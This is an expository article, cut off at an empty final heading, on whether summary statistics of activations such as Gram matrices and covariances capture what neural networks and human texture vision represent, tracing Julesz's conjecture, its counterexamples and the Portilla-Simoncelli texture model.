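# Whether Summary Statistics of Neural Activations Capture What Networks Represent

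## What a summary statistic of activations is, and how it can be tested

A summary statistic of neural activations is a quantity, such as an average or a table of correlations, that researchers compute from a neural network's activations and study in place of them. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and a unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. VGG-19, an image-recognition network that much of this research relies on, produces about 3.2 million activations in its first layer alone for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, while a common summary of that layer has 2,080 distinct entries.

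Summarizing activations with statistics comes from vision science, where Béla Julesz conjectured in the 1960s that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if their low-order statistics match. How much the lost detail matters depends on what was averaged and on what the person or network reading the representation needs from it.

### Activations, channels and order

In a convolutional network such as VGG-19, each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter, or channel, outputs one activation at every position. VGG-19's first layer has 64 channels. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, tokens (words or pieces of words) take the place of positions, and each token has its own list of activations. A summary statistic averages activations over positions, inputs or tokens, which discards information about where each activation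 occurred.

The order of a statistic is the number of variables multiplied together before averaging. A mean has order one. The covariance of x₁ and x₂ has order two, because it is the average product of the two variables after each variable's mean is subtracted from it. A variance is the covariance of a variable with itself, and a correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and +1. A statistic that averages products of three variables has order three, and so on.

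Tables of higher-order statistics quickly become very large. As Fischer, René and colleagues (2022) note in *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions*, a table of order n over N variables has Nⁿ entries. For the MNIST handwritten digits, which are 28 by 28 pixels, that makes 784 means, about 615,000 covariance entries and about 482 million third-order entries. Many of these are duplicates, since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, but this growth is one good reason most summaries stop at order two.

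Statistics of text also have orders. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) encodes each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for that token, and proves that the averages of products of these entries are exactly the frequencies of token combinations. How often "York" follows "New" is therefore a second-order statistic, and the frequency of a three-word phrase is a third-order one.

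### The channel Gram matrix

Write a convolutional layer's response to one image as a table F, with a row for each channel and a column for each position. The channel Gram matrix is G = FFᵀ. Its entry for channels i and j is

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk,

the product of the two channels' activations at position k, summed over all positions. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, made this matrix the basis of a method for generating textures. Berger and Memisevic (2016), in *Incorporating long-range consistency in CNN-based texture generation*, explain its entries this way: the diagonal holds each channel's overall energy, and the off-diagonal entries measure how far two channels are active at the same place.

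Some papers divide G by the number of positions, which changes only its scale. Berger and Memisevic do this, and so does *Gram-MMD* (2026), a proposed measure of how realistic generated images look, which also extends the matrix to transformers by treating image patches as positions. Because the channel means are not subtracted, G divided by the number of positions equals the covariance of the channels plus the products of their means.

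Shuffling the positions leaves G as it was, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A tiny layer with two channels and four positions shows what this costs:

| Pattern | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Striped | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Halved | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |

In both patterns, the product of each channel with itself sums to 2 and the product of the two channels sums to 0, so the Gram matrices are identical, even though one pattern alternates and the other is divided into two halves. Swapping the second and third positions of the striped pattern produces the halved one. Every statistic that combines activations only at the same position therefore has the same value for both, even if it subtracts the means or uses higher-order products.

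What does separate them is a second-order statistic on different variables. Berger and Memisevic multiply feature maps with shifted copies of feature maps. Take channel 1 and multiply each activation by its right-hand neighbour: the striped pattern gives a sum of 0 and the halved pattern a sum of 1. (The shifted matrix still averages over the whole image, so it records which responses lie next to each other and not where in the picture they lie.)

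Changes other than shuffles can also leave G the same. For example, a single channel has a sum of squares of 4 whether its activations are (2, 0, 0, 0), with one strong response, or (1, 1, 1, 1), with an even response across positions. In general, G determines F only up to a rotation or reflection of the space whose axes are the positions.

How much the Gram matrix G discards varies enormously with depth. In VGG-19's first layer, which has 64 channels and 50,176 positions, it discards almost everything. The last pooling layer has 512 channels and only 49 positions, so its Gram matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, about five times the layer's 25,088 activations. Rotations in 49 dimensions have 1,176 degrees of freedom, so by a simple count G loses only roughly that many of the layer's 25,088.

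The shuffle rearranges positions in the layer, not pixels in the photograph. Each activation depends on a neighbourhood of pixels, which widens with depth, so G still reflects the local arrangement of the image. G can also reflect absolute position. Gatys and colleagues found that some channels in VGG-19, from the third block of layers onwards, are strongly active only along the edges of the image, probably because the network pads the border with zeros.

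### The stimulus Gram matrix

The stimulus Gram matrix is a different table with almost the same name. To compute it, a researcher shows a network many inputs and records a layer's response to each as one row of a table X, with a column for each unit. The matrix is K = XXᵀ. Its entry for inputs a and b is the product of each unit's responses to the two, summed over units, and is large when the layer responds strongly and similarly to both. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) uses this matrix to compare networks, after subtracting from each unit its mean over the inputs.

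K stays the same under any rotation of the units. If Q is a rotation, the new responses are XQ, and (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, since QQᵀ is the identity. For example, a layer of two units might respond to a photograph of a cat with (1, 0) and to one of a dog with (0, 1). Rotating by 45 degrees changes these responses to about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each response still has length 1 and their dot product is still 0, so K is unchanged, even though each unit was originally active for only one animal and is now active for both.

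This is mostly an advantage for comparing networks, because the numbering of units is arbitrary and renumbering them is one of the transformations that leave K unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues also argue that if a network's starting weights favour no direction, a fixed rotation of the activations does not change the distribution of possible training runs. But Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, point out that some word representations have meaningful axes, such as a scale from "bright" to "dark", and that it makes no sense to treat a rotated copy of these as equivalent.

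Suppose a researcher flattens a convolutional layer, so that every combination of channel and position counts as a unit. Shuffling the positions in the same way for every image only renumbers the units, so K stays the same. Fischer and colleagues make the same observation about shuffling pixels. Shuffling the positions differently for each image changes K. Neither kind of shuffle changes the G of any single image.

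The two constructions are nevertheless closely related. Multiplying X the other way round, as XᵀX, gives a units-by-units matrix that, if X is centred, is proportional to the covariance of the units over the inputs. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) treats K as a covariance across stimuli, the counterpart of the covariance across neurons. Kornblith and colleagues also give an identity that links the two matrices. If the K of one network is multiplied entry by entry with the K of another, the sum of the results equals the sum of the squared dot products between every unit of one network and every unit of the other. A comparison built on that sum therefore uses only second-order statistics of the units, even though K has a separate row for each input.

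### Why order depends on the variables

"Second-order" sounds like a fixed amount of information. It isn't, and three variables are enough to show why. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ each be +1 or −1. Class A contains the four combinations whose product is +1, equally often:

(+1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, −1), (−1, +1, −1), (−1, −1, +1).

Class B contains the four triples whose product is −1, which are the class A triples with every sign reversed. In both classes, each variable is positive half the time, so every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. The product of any two variables is +1 in two of the triples and −1 in the other two, so every covariance is 0. The means and covariances are therefore identical in the two classes. The classes differ only at third order, where the average of x₁x₂x₃ is +1 in class A and −1 in class B.

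If we add a unit u that computes x₁x₂, then u always equals x₃ in class A and −x₃ in class B. The correlation between u and x₃ is +1 in class A and −1 in class B, so a second-order statistic now distinguishes the classes, although only the list of variables has changed, not the data. A network can compute u with simple units. For values of ±1, x₁x₂ equals |x₁ + x₂| − 1, and two rectified units (units that output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise) can supply the absolute value. A purely linear unit could not replace u, because any weighted sum of the three variables has the same mean and variance in both classes.

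Fischer and colleagues ran a similar experiment. They built two classes of points in the plane with identical means and covariances but third-order statistics of opposite sign. Networks trained on the points themselves reached about 96% accuracy. A version that received only each class's mean and covariance stayed at chance, but including the third-order statistics in the first layer raised its accuracy almost to that of the networks trained on the points. After that layer, the means and covariances of the activations could distinguish the classes, because the nonlinearity had converted the third-order difference into differences in these lower-order statistics.

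A claim that "covariances suffice" is meaningless unless it specifies the variables. Covariances of pixels and covariances of activations in a network's tenth layer are both second-order statistics, but the activation covariances can depend on very high-order statistics of the pixels.

### Indistinguishability, decoding and substitution

"The statistic captures what the network represents" can mean at least three things, and each has its own test.

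Texture researchers use an indistinguishability test based on matched synthesis. They compute the statistic on an original image, then adjust random noise until its statistic matches. If an observer cannot tell the result from the original, the two images are metamers for that observer. Gatys and colleagues give the usual criterion for textures, that synthesis succeeds if a human cannot tell the original from the copy. A failure is more informative than a success, because one visible difference proves that the statistic lacks something the observer uses, while a success applies only to the images and viewing conditions tested.

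In a decoding test, a researcher tries to predict some property of the input from the statistic alone, usually with a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the statistic's entries. Gatys and colleagues trained such a readout to identify the object in a photograph from the channel Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer. The correct label was among its top five predictions 87.7% of the time, compared with 88.6% for the full network. But when they synthesised a new image from the Gram matrices of an ordinary photograph, it kept local detail and lost the overall arrangement of the scene, so the same kind of statistic passed the decoding test and failed the synthesis test. They think this is to be expected because a network that classifies objects does not need to output their locations. The readout probably also benefits from the size of that last Gram matrix, which gives it 131,328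 numbers to weight. A successful decoder shows that the statistic contains the information, but doesn't show whether the network's later layers use it.

Testing whether a network uses a statistic requires an intervention. In a substitution test, the researcher replaces real data or activations with random ones that share the statistic and checks whether the network behaves as before. Belrose and colleagues give the clearest version, which has two parts. If a network relies only on statistics up to some order, then changing those statistics in examples of class A to match class B should make the network classify them as B, and removing all higher-order statistics should not reduce its accuracy. Researchers remove the higher-order statistics by drawing new samples that are as random as the retained statistics allow. When the retained statistics are a mean and a covariance and the values are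 unbounded, the most random distribution is a Gaussian, which is why Gaussian samples are so often used as substitutes.

Image classifiers met both conditions early in training and then stopped meeting them. In one grafting experiment, Belrose and colleagues edited each pixel's distribution of values to match another class. The networks assigned the edited images to that class between roughly step 16 and step 4,096 of training, most reliably around step 512. Later they became sensitive to higher-order statistics. Means and covariances pass a substitution test for a network early in training, but they would fail it with people. Random images with the means and covariances of classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, look nothing like airplanes, cats or trucks.

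The same test works on activations inside a network. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, drew Gaussian vectors with the mean and covariance of natural activations in three language models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B). They passed both kinds of vector through the layers that follow and measured how much each vector's length changed. Natural activations generally grew somewhat, while the Gaussian ones tended to shrink at many layers. A threshold on this growth separated the two kinds well. At the best layer of each model, the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation grew more than a randomly chosen Gaussian one was 0.965 in Qwen, 0.983 in Llama and 0.997 in OLMo. The mean and covariance therefore leave out something that affects how the layers transform activations.

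It is less clear from that measurement whether the omission affects the model's output. Finlayson and colleagues also found that the Gaussian vectors became more like natural ones as they passed through later layers, which they interpret as error correction. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) took real activations from an early layer of GPT-2, an older language model, and moved each in 100 small steps towards either another real activation or a random point drawn with the same mean and covariance as real activations. It recorded both the displacement near the end of the network and the change in the probabilities of the next token. A substitute activation could have the wrong length and still not change the next word, so the result of a substitution test always depends on which behaviour the experimenter compares.

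## Julesz's textures and the statistics of pixels

The indistinguishability test is about half a century older than its use on neural networks. Béla Julesz, a psychologist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, noticed that people can tell some pairs of textures apart at a glance and others only by close inspection. In 1962 he asked whether statistics of the images could predict which pairs are easy to tell apart. He made pairs of random textures with a Markov process, which chooses each dot's brightness with odds that depend on the dots just before it. The textures in each pair had the same frequencies of single brightnesses and of brightness pairs but different frequencies of triples, and viewers could not tell them apart without close inspection.

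Markov processes generate one-dimensional sequences, but textures are two-dimensional. In 1973 Julesz, Gilbert, Shepp and Frisch introduced three methods for making pairs of two-dimensional textures that matched in the same way, and viewers could not tell these apart either. They proposed, in what is now called the Julesz conjecture, that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if the textures have the same first-order and second-order statistics, even if their higher-order statistics differ.

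One simple pair of test textures consists of a page scattered with copies of a letter, such as A, and the same page with every copy upside down. Rotating a shape by 180 degrees does not change its second-order statistics, because any two points stay the same distance apart and the line between them keeps its orientation. People usually cannot tell these textures apart at a glance, even though an upright A looks quite unlike an inverted one. Yellott (1993), in *Implications of triple correlation uniqueness for texture statistics and the Julesz conjecture*, counts this among the surprising findings of Julesz's research.

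The conjecture also had a plausible mechanism. Higher-order statistics take more computation, and a quick glance presumably allows only a little. The retina and the primary visual cortex contain simple filters that add up light with positive and negative weights. Victor, Conte and Chubb (2017) point out in *Textures as Probes of Visual Processing* that filters like these are enough to extract second-order statistics if later stages pool their squared outputs. This works because the square of a weighted sum of pixels contains only products of two pixels.

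### The joint probabilities of pixel pairs

Julesz's variables were pixels, and he defined the order of a statistic by a thought experiment in which a shape with n corners is thrown onto the image at random many times. The nth-order statistics are the frequencies with which its corners land on each combination of colours. A single point gives the first-order statistics, a line segment (a "dipole") the second-order ones, and a triangle the third-order ones. The second-order statistics are therefore the joint probabilities of every pair of colours at every separation and orientation.

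In a black-and-white texture, this table contains no more information than the correlations do, because the share of black pixels and the frequency of black–black pairs determine the other combinations, apart from effects at the edges of the picture. With several grey levels, the table contains more. Yellott's example uses two three-pixel strips, with brightnesses 4, 4, 1 and 2, 5, 2. Multiplying each strip by itself, pixel by pixel, and adding the products gives 33 for both. If the copy is shifted by one pixel, both give 20, and if it is shifted by two, both give 4. The strips therefore have identical autocorrelations (sums of products at each shift), but they share no grey levels, so their second-order statistics in Julesz's sense are completely different. His conjecture required a stricter match than equal covariances, closer to matching the word-pair frequencies that Belrose and colleagues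 use for text.

### The counterexamples of 1978

Julesz knew of exceptions early. Victor and colleagues trace some of them to his 1962 paper, where they involved how dots connect or clump together. The damaging exceptions came in 1978, when Caelli and Julesz built pairs of textures from small patterns of four disks, with the same dipole statistics in both textures of a pair. Caelli, Julesz and Gilbert (1978) write in *On perceptual analyzers underlying visual texture discrimination* that some of the disks could still fall nearly into a line, and that viewers separated those textures without effort. Caelli and Julesz concluded that vision has two classes of analyser. One responds to differences between dipoles, and the other, which includes a detector for near-alignment, operates when the dipoles match.

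Julesz, Gilbert and Victor (1978), in *Visual discrimination of textures with identical third-order statistics*, went one order higher. Their "even" texture takes only a few steps to build:

1. Colour every pixel in the first row and the first column black or white by tossing a fair coin.
2. Go to the first empty pixel, which completes a 2×2 block with its neighbours above, to the left and diagonally above left.
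3. Choose its colour so that the block has an even number of white pixels.
4. Repeat along each row until the image is full.

If the coin gives white, white, black, white for the top row and white, black, black, white for the left column, the rule forces everything else:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | white | white | black | white |
| Row 1 | black | black | white | black |
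| Row 2 | black | black | white | black |
| Row 3 | white | white | black | white |

Every row is either a copy of the top row or its exact reversal, and this makes the statistics easy to work out. Write +1 for white and −1 for black. A block has an even number of white pixels exactly when the product of its four values is +1, and the pixel in row r and column c has the value

s(r, c) = a(r) · b(c).

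Here b(c) is the value at the top of column c, and a(r) is +1 if row r copies the top row and −1 if it flips every value in it. All of these are independent fair coin tosses except a(0), which is always +1.

A group of pixels with values ±1 has the same joint probabilities as random noise if the product of the pixels, averaged over all the images that the recipe can produce, is 0 for the whole group and for every smaller selection from it. Any group of up to three pixels meets this condition, because at least one coin toss remains in each product and makes it average 0. With one or three pixels, at least one column contains an odd number of them, so that column's toss b(c) remains. The same is true of two pixels in different columns. If two pixels share a column, b(c) cancels, but they lie in different rows, so at least one toss a(r) remains.

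The even texture therefore has exactly the same one-, two- and three-point statistics as noise. But the product of the four pixels at the corners of any rectangle is always +1, because each a and each b in the product occurs twice, while in noise it averages 0. This is the three-variable parity example from the previous section with a fourth variable added.

People see the difference at once. Julesz and colleagues attributed this to differences in local "granularity". They also made an "odd" texture, in which every 2×2 block has an odd number of white pixels. Viewers easily distinguish it from both noise and the even texture, although all three have the same statistics up to third order. Yellott notes that an even image becomes an odd one if you flip every pixel that lies in both an odd-numbered row and an odd-numbered column. Three quarters of the pixels stay the same, but the two images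 look plainly different.

So a summary of pixel pairs, or even of pixel triples, can lose something that viewers notice immediately. But most of the texture pairs that Julesz tried in the 1960s and early 1970s matched the conjecture's predictions.

### From pixels to textons

Julesz gave up the conjecture but kept part of the idea behind it. In *Textons, the elements of texture perception, and their interactions*, Julesz (1981) argued that people cannot process third-order or higher statistics over a whole image at a glance. When they can tell apart textures with equal second-order statistics, he argued, they rely on a few conspicuous local features, which he called textons. *Colour and Texture Descriptors for Visual Recognition*, a historical overview, describes textons as elongated blobs with particular widths, orientations and proportions. It adds that for Julesz only their first-order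 distribution mattered at a glance, meaning that a viewer registers how many textons of each kind an area contains but needs close inspection to notice how they are arranged.

Textons replace pixel values with new variables, which can lower the order of the statistics in which two textures differ, as the added unit did in the three-variable example. A detector that multiplies the four values in each 2×2 block averages +1 over the even texture, −1 over the odd texture and about 0 over noise, so its mean is enough to tell the three apart. According to Victor and colleagues, Julesz and his co-workers had pointed out that first- or second-order mechanisms could detect the features in some of the exceptions if they worked on a preprocessed image instead of the raw one.

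Texton theory had a serious gap, because Julesz never gave a method for computing textons from an image. Without one, it is tempting to name a new texton whenever people separate two textures that the existing list doesn't distinguish. Later models filled the gap with explicit filters, first wavelets and then the layers of neural networks. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) traces the network models back to Julesz's intuition that texture perception rests on correlations between local features.

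### One image or an ensemble

The counterexamples led to a separate argument over what it means for two textures to have "the same statistics". The even texture is a recipe for generating images, and the calculation above averages over all the images it can produce. A viewer looks at only one of those images, and its statistics can differ from the average.

Diaconis and Freedman analysed the conjecture mathematically in 1981 and described a family of random textures that includes both noise and the even texture. They proved that every member is third-order ergodic, which means that the third-order statistics of a single image converge to the recipe's averages as the image grows. Gagalowicz objected in the same year that people only see finite patches, so any visible difference must come from the patches themselves, and finite patches of even and odd texture have clearly different second-order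 statistics. He used linear programming, an optimisation method, to construct textures whose own second-order statistics differed by only about 2%. People still separated them quite easily, which is probably the cleanest evidence that the original conjecture is false.

Yellott pressed the objection much further. He proved that the third-order statistics of a finite image determine the image completely, except for its position on the page. The proof uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). The autocorrelation fixes every amplitude and no phase. The triple correlation, which multiplies an image by two shifted copies of itself, also fixes the phases. Suppose that two images with transforms F and G have the same triple correlation. Then, for all frequencies α and β,

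F(α)F(β)F(−α−β) = G(α)G(β)G(−α−β).

Let H = G/F. Near frequency zero, where neither transform vanishes, the equation reduces to H(α)H(β) = H(α+β). The only suitable solutions are H(α) = exp(2πicα) for some constant c, and multiplying a transform by that factor shifts the image by c. For a finite image, the transform near zero determines the transform everywhere, so the second image must be a shifted copy of the first.

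If this is right, no two different finite images can have identical third-order statistics. Yellott concluded that a third-order version of the conjecture is trivially true, and that the even and odd textures never tested it. In the samples he checked, which were 50 by 50 pixels, the second- and third-order statistics were far from identical. This is because an even image of that size depends on only 99 coin tosses, compared with 2,500 for noise, so by his estimate its statistics stray about five times as far from their expected values.

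The conjecture turned out to be empty at second order too. Yellott had offered his own pair of images as an exact counterexample to the original conjecture. Chubb and Yellott (2000), in *Every discrete, finite image is uniquely determined by its dipole histogram*, showed that the pair matched only in its black–black dipoles, and that no two different finite images can match in all their dipoles.

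Their short argument recovers a row of pixels one at a time. Exactly one dipole spans the full width of the row, and its left end is the first pixel, so the table of dipoles gives that pixel's colour. Two dipoles are one step shorter, and their left ends are the first and second pixels. Subtracting the first pixel's contribution gives the colour of the second, and the same method gives the third and so on along the row. Chubb and Yellott call it curious that this reconstruction never uses the relation between the two ends of a dipole. They answer "Perhaps not much" to the question of what light their theorem sheds on models of texture processing.

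Victor replied to Yellott in 1994 that the conjecture was about ensembles, or collections of images, and that any single image is only a sample of a texture. Victor and colleagues define a visual texture as an ensemble in which averaging across one image gives the same result as averaging across all images at one location. Such a texture has to be infinite, or at least the procedure for generating it must work at any size. Yellott's theorem does not hold in general for infinite images, as Yellott and Iverson (1992) had already pointed out in *Uniqueness properties of higher-order autocorrelation functions*. *Equivalence of Julesz and Gibbs Texture Ensembles* later made a similar definition precise, defining a texture as the largest set of images that share the chosen statistics as the image grows to infinity.

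Yellott had anticipated this kind of reply. He argued that any two images can count as samples of one recipe or of two different ones, so a claim about ensembles predicts nothing definite about a particular pair. This objection is fair for a single pair of images, but it matters much less in an experiment that fixes the recipes beforehand and draws new samples on every trial, as vision scientists normally do. The accidental differences between an even patch and a noise patch change from trial to trial, so a viewer cannot learn to rely on any particular one. Even patches do stray further from the average than noise patches, and a viewer might notice that. But the typical size of these deviations depends on products of four pixels, so it is itself a fourth-order statistic of the ensemble.

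One of Yellott's own observations also fits the ensemble view better than the view that people compare accidental differences between patches. People do not separate 10-by-10-pixel patches of odd texture and noise at a glance, even though the patches' third-order statistics differ greatly. They easily separate 50-by-50-pixel patches, whose third-order statistics are much closer but which provide more evidence for the four-pixel rule.

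People use that evidence inefficiently, though. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels contains 81 blocks, and all 81 would be odd in only about one in 2⁸¹ patches of noise. A detector that checked every block would almost never confuse the texture with noise.

### How sensitive people are to each statistic

The even texture shows how little we learn by asking only whether people can see a statistic. It is more useful to measure how strong the statistic must be before they notice it. Victor and Conte made this possible in 2012 with a set of black-and-white textures defined by their 2×2 blocks. A block can have 16 patterns, but a texture must have the same statistics everywhere, which leaves 10 independent numbers: one for single pixels, four for pairs, four for triples and one for all four pixels together. The experimenter sets one or two of these and otherwise makes the texture as random as possible.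 In the space these numbers define, noise is at the centre, and the even and odd textures are at the two ends of the four-pixel axis.

Tesileanu, Conte and colleagues extended the method to black, grey and white pixels in *Efficient coding of natural scene statistics predicts discrimination thresholds for grayscale textures* (2020). A block then has 81 possible patterns, and the space has 66 dimensions: 2 for single pixels, 16 for pairs, 32 for triples and 16 for groups of four. They numbered the grey levels 0, 1 and 2, and described pairs in Julesz's full sense, by how often the sum or difference of two levels leaves each possible remainder when divided by 3.

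They aimed to predict people's sensitivity from photographs alone. They cut photographs of natural scenes into patches, filtered out the average correlation between pixels and reduced each patch to equal shares of black, grey and white. Then they measured how much each statistic varied from patch to patch. A viewer learns little about a scene from a statistic that hardly varies in nature, so a brain that has to judge textures from small samples should concentrate on the statistics that vary most. They therefore predicted that the threshold in each direction of the space would be inversely proportional to the standard deviation in that direction.

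To measure real thresholds, they showed people a square of 64 by 64 pixels for 120 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Either a strip of 16 by 64 pixels near one of the four edges had structure and the background was noise, or the other way round. Viewers had to say which edge the strip was near. The threshold was the strength of the structure at which they were right 62.5% of the time, halfway between chance and a perfect score. Six people took part, including one author, and two to five of them were tested in each direction.

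The experiment gave 311 thresholds for pair statistics, and the median error of the predictions was about 13%. The thresholds do not differ enormously, so even uninformative predictions could have fairly small errors. When Tesileanu and colleagues shuffled the measured thresholds at random, the median error was mostly between 24% and 31%. A stricter shuffle, which kept neighbouring directions together, gave 16% to 22%. The photographs therefore did help predict the thresholds, though less than the 13% error alone suggests. The method predicts only relative sensitivity, because a single scaling factor fitted to the data sets the overall level.

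Some of the errors were systematic. The predictions were consistently too low in the directions where people were least sensitive, and people did slightly better than predicted when a texture combined two kinds of correlation. Flipping or rotating the textures left both the predicted and the measured thresholds essentially unchanged, though the procedure did not guarantee this. A second collection of photographs gave a median error of 16%.

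Natural scenes varied far less in their three- and four-pixel statistics than in their pair statistics, so the theory predicted that viewers would have poor sensitivity to the higher-order ones. As predicted, viewers' performance in most of these directions was too close to chance to give a reliable threshold. Tesileanu and colleagues conclude that correlations beyond second order are "not salient", which the even texture seems to contradict.

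Differences in the statistic's strength explain most of the conflict. In the even texture, every block obeys the rule, so the four-pixel statistic is at its maximum. A high threshold means that people notice the statistic only when it is close to that maximum, and an experiment's failure to measure a threshold does not prove that people are blind to the statistic. The two results also concern different textures, because the four-pixel rules for three grey levels use remainders after division by 3 instead of the black-and-white rule of even blocks. Insensitivity to one kind of texture is therefore weak evidence of insensitivity to the other.

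A statistic's order alone doesn't determine whether people can see differences in it. Victor and colleagues describe some higher-order statistics that make textures easy to tell apart and large classes of others that don't. They report that the brain extracts the visible ones mainly in V2, the area that follows primary visual cortex.

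## Statistics of filter responses and peripheral vision

Texton theory had no procedure for computing textons from an image. Portilla and Simoncelli (2000), in *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients*, avoided this problem by measuring statistics on the responses of a fixed bank of filters. They kept the general form of Julesz's conjecture, that textures look alike if they agree on a particular set of statistics, and searched for a set that works. Most of the statistics they chose are still second-order, but are computed on filter responses instead of pixels.

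### The filter bank

The filters form a "steerable pyramid", which splits a greyscale image into bands. Each oriented band holds the responses, across the whole image, of a filter tuned to one orientation and one scale, fine or coarse. Four orientations and four scales give 16 oriented bands, and two more bands hold the finest detail and the blurred remainder. The oriented filters roughly resemble the receptive fields of cells in primary visual cortex (V1).

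Each oriented filter consists of a symmetric filter, which responds best to lines, and an antisymmetric filter, which responds best to edges. Portilla and Simoncelli treat their responses, a and b, as one complex number a + ib. Its magnitude, √(a² + b²), measures how much structure of that orientation and scale lies near a position. Its phase, or angle, indicates the kind of structure: 0 on a white line, π on a dark line, and π/2 or −π/2 on an edge, depending on which side is brighter.

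### The four groups of statistics

The model has 710 numbers, which their formulas divide as follows:

| Group | Numbers | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Marginals | 17 | The distribution of brightness in the image and in blurred versions of it |
| Correlations within a band | 125 | Products of a blurred image with shifted copies of itself |
| Magnitude correlations | 472 | Products of response magnitudes at neighbouring positions, orientations and scales |
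| Phase relations | 96 | Whether features at adjacent scales are lines or edges, and of which polarity |

The marginals include skewness and kurtosis, which use the third and fourth powers of a single variable to measure how lopsided and how heavy-tailed its distribution is. The correlations within a band use shifts of up to three steps in each direction, and a step covers more of the picture in the blurrier versions. Blurring only takes weighted sums of pixels, so these 125 correlations add no information beyond pixel correlations and cannot distinguish Julesz's even texture from noise.

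Correlations between the magnitudes of filter responses can capture structure that correlations between the raw responses miss. Suppose two filters give the responses (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) at four positions. Their correlation is 0, because the products 1 and −1 cancel. The magnitudes are (1, 1, 0, 0) for both filters, so their correlation is 1. This pattern is common in real images, where a contour produces strong responses in several filters at the same place while the signs of the responses vary along it. When Portilla and Simoncelli ran their model on a pair of 1978 textures with equal third-order pixel statistics, it reproduced the look of each one, and the two textures differed most in their magnitude correlations.

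The phase statistic needs a small trick. Phase changes steadily with distance from a feature, and it changes twice as fast in a fine band as in the next coarser one. At distance d from a feature of phase θ, the coarse response c has phase θ + ωd and the fine response f has phase θ + 2ωd, where ω is the coarse band's rate of change. Doubling the coarse phase and subtracting the fine one gives

2(θ + ωd) − (θ + 2ωd) = θ,

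so the distance drops out and only the type of feature remains. The model computes this as c²f\*/|c|, where f\* is f with the sign of its phase reversed, and averages it over the image.

### Synthesis and what each group contributes

To test the statistics, Portilla and Simoncelli used matched synthesis:

1. Start with Gaussian noise that has the mean and variance of the original.
2. Split it into bands.
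3. Working from the coarsest scale to the finest, adjust the bands until their magnitude and phase statistics match the original's, and correct the blurred images along the way.
4. Put the image back together and correct the distribution of its pixels.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The loop is necessary because each correction slightly disturbs the statistics that earlier corrections matched. To limit this, a typical correction changes the image as little as possible. For a statistic φ with target value t, it replaces the image x with x + λ∇φ(x), a step in the direction in which φ changes fastest, with λ chosen so that the new image has φ = t. There is no proof that the procedure converges, but it settled after about 50 rounds on the hundreds of textures tested.

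They then left out one group of statistics at a time. Without the correlations within a band, periodic patterns and long-range structure were lost. Without the magnitude correlations, high-contrast spots no longer lined up along edges. Without the phase relations, textures with strong shading looked much flatter and lost shadow detail. Leaving out the marginals also spoiled some textures. The marginals matter most for images with only a few grey levels, because they restrict every pixel to those levels, such as black or white.

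None of this proves that the four groups are the right ones. Portilla and Simoncelli found them by trial and error. They started with correlations, collected the textures that were reproduced worst, and added a statistic to fix them. They judged the results by informal inspection and acknowledge that a different set might do as well or better.

The full model still fails in ways that its averages explain. They made four artificial textures to show this:

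- Straight bars at all orientations come back as curved segments. The model can tell straight from curved only if all the contours share an orientation.
- Bars in several shades of grey lose their abrupt ends.
- Outlines of ellipses come back as lines of the right thickness and curvature, but most of them don't close.
- Polygons of constant grey come back with bright or dark lines along some of their borders. Edges of the two polarities are equally common, so their phases of π/2 and −π/2 cancel in the average, and the statistic can no longer distinguish edges from lines.

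Among the photographs, pine shoots and beans show similar faults. Synthesizing from the averaged statistics of two textures produces a patchwork, with some regions like one texture and some like the other, rather than a texture in between.

### Which statistics matter most

More recent studies have ranked the statistics automatically. In *StatTexNet*, Koevesdi, DuTell and colleagues (2023) trained a single layer of weights to compress a related set of 150 statistics into 50 numbers. They trained it to make these numbers similar for crops of the same texture photograph and dissimilar for crops of different photographs. They then ranked each statistic by its weights and by its Shapley value, a measure of how much an input contributes to an output. The variance of the oriented bands and the mean magnitudes ranked near the top, and correlations between phases consistently ranked last. Benjamin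 Balas had also found the phase statistics unimportant in an earlier study of human texture discrimination.

As a check, Koevesdi and colleagues trained the same layer on synthetic textures that matched only statistics of single bands. As expected, those statistics then mattered more. On the larger dataset, their share of the top 15 places rose from 36% to 75% in the ranking by weights and from 33% to 49% in the ranking by Shapley values.

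A statistic can rank low and still be necessary for some textures. The ranking measures how much each statistic helps to sort crops, averaged over thousands of photographs, whereas Portilla and Simoncelli needed only a few shaded textures to show that the phase relations contribute something no other group does. Koevesdi and colleagues' syntheses also varied by texture. Synthesis of a lined texture still worked without the phase correlations but failed completely without the mean magnitudes, while a painted surface came out badly even with all 150 statistics.

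In *GramStatTexNet*, DuTell, Kovesdi and colleagues (2024) replaced the hand-picked list with the whole Gram matrix of the pyramid's bands and trained the layer to weight the matrix's entries. They report in a conference abstract that most weights were near zero and that the bands' autocorrelations received the largest.

### Metamers at the edge of vision

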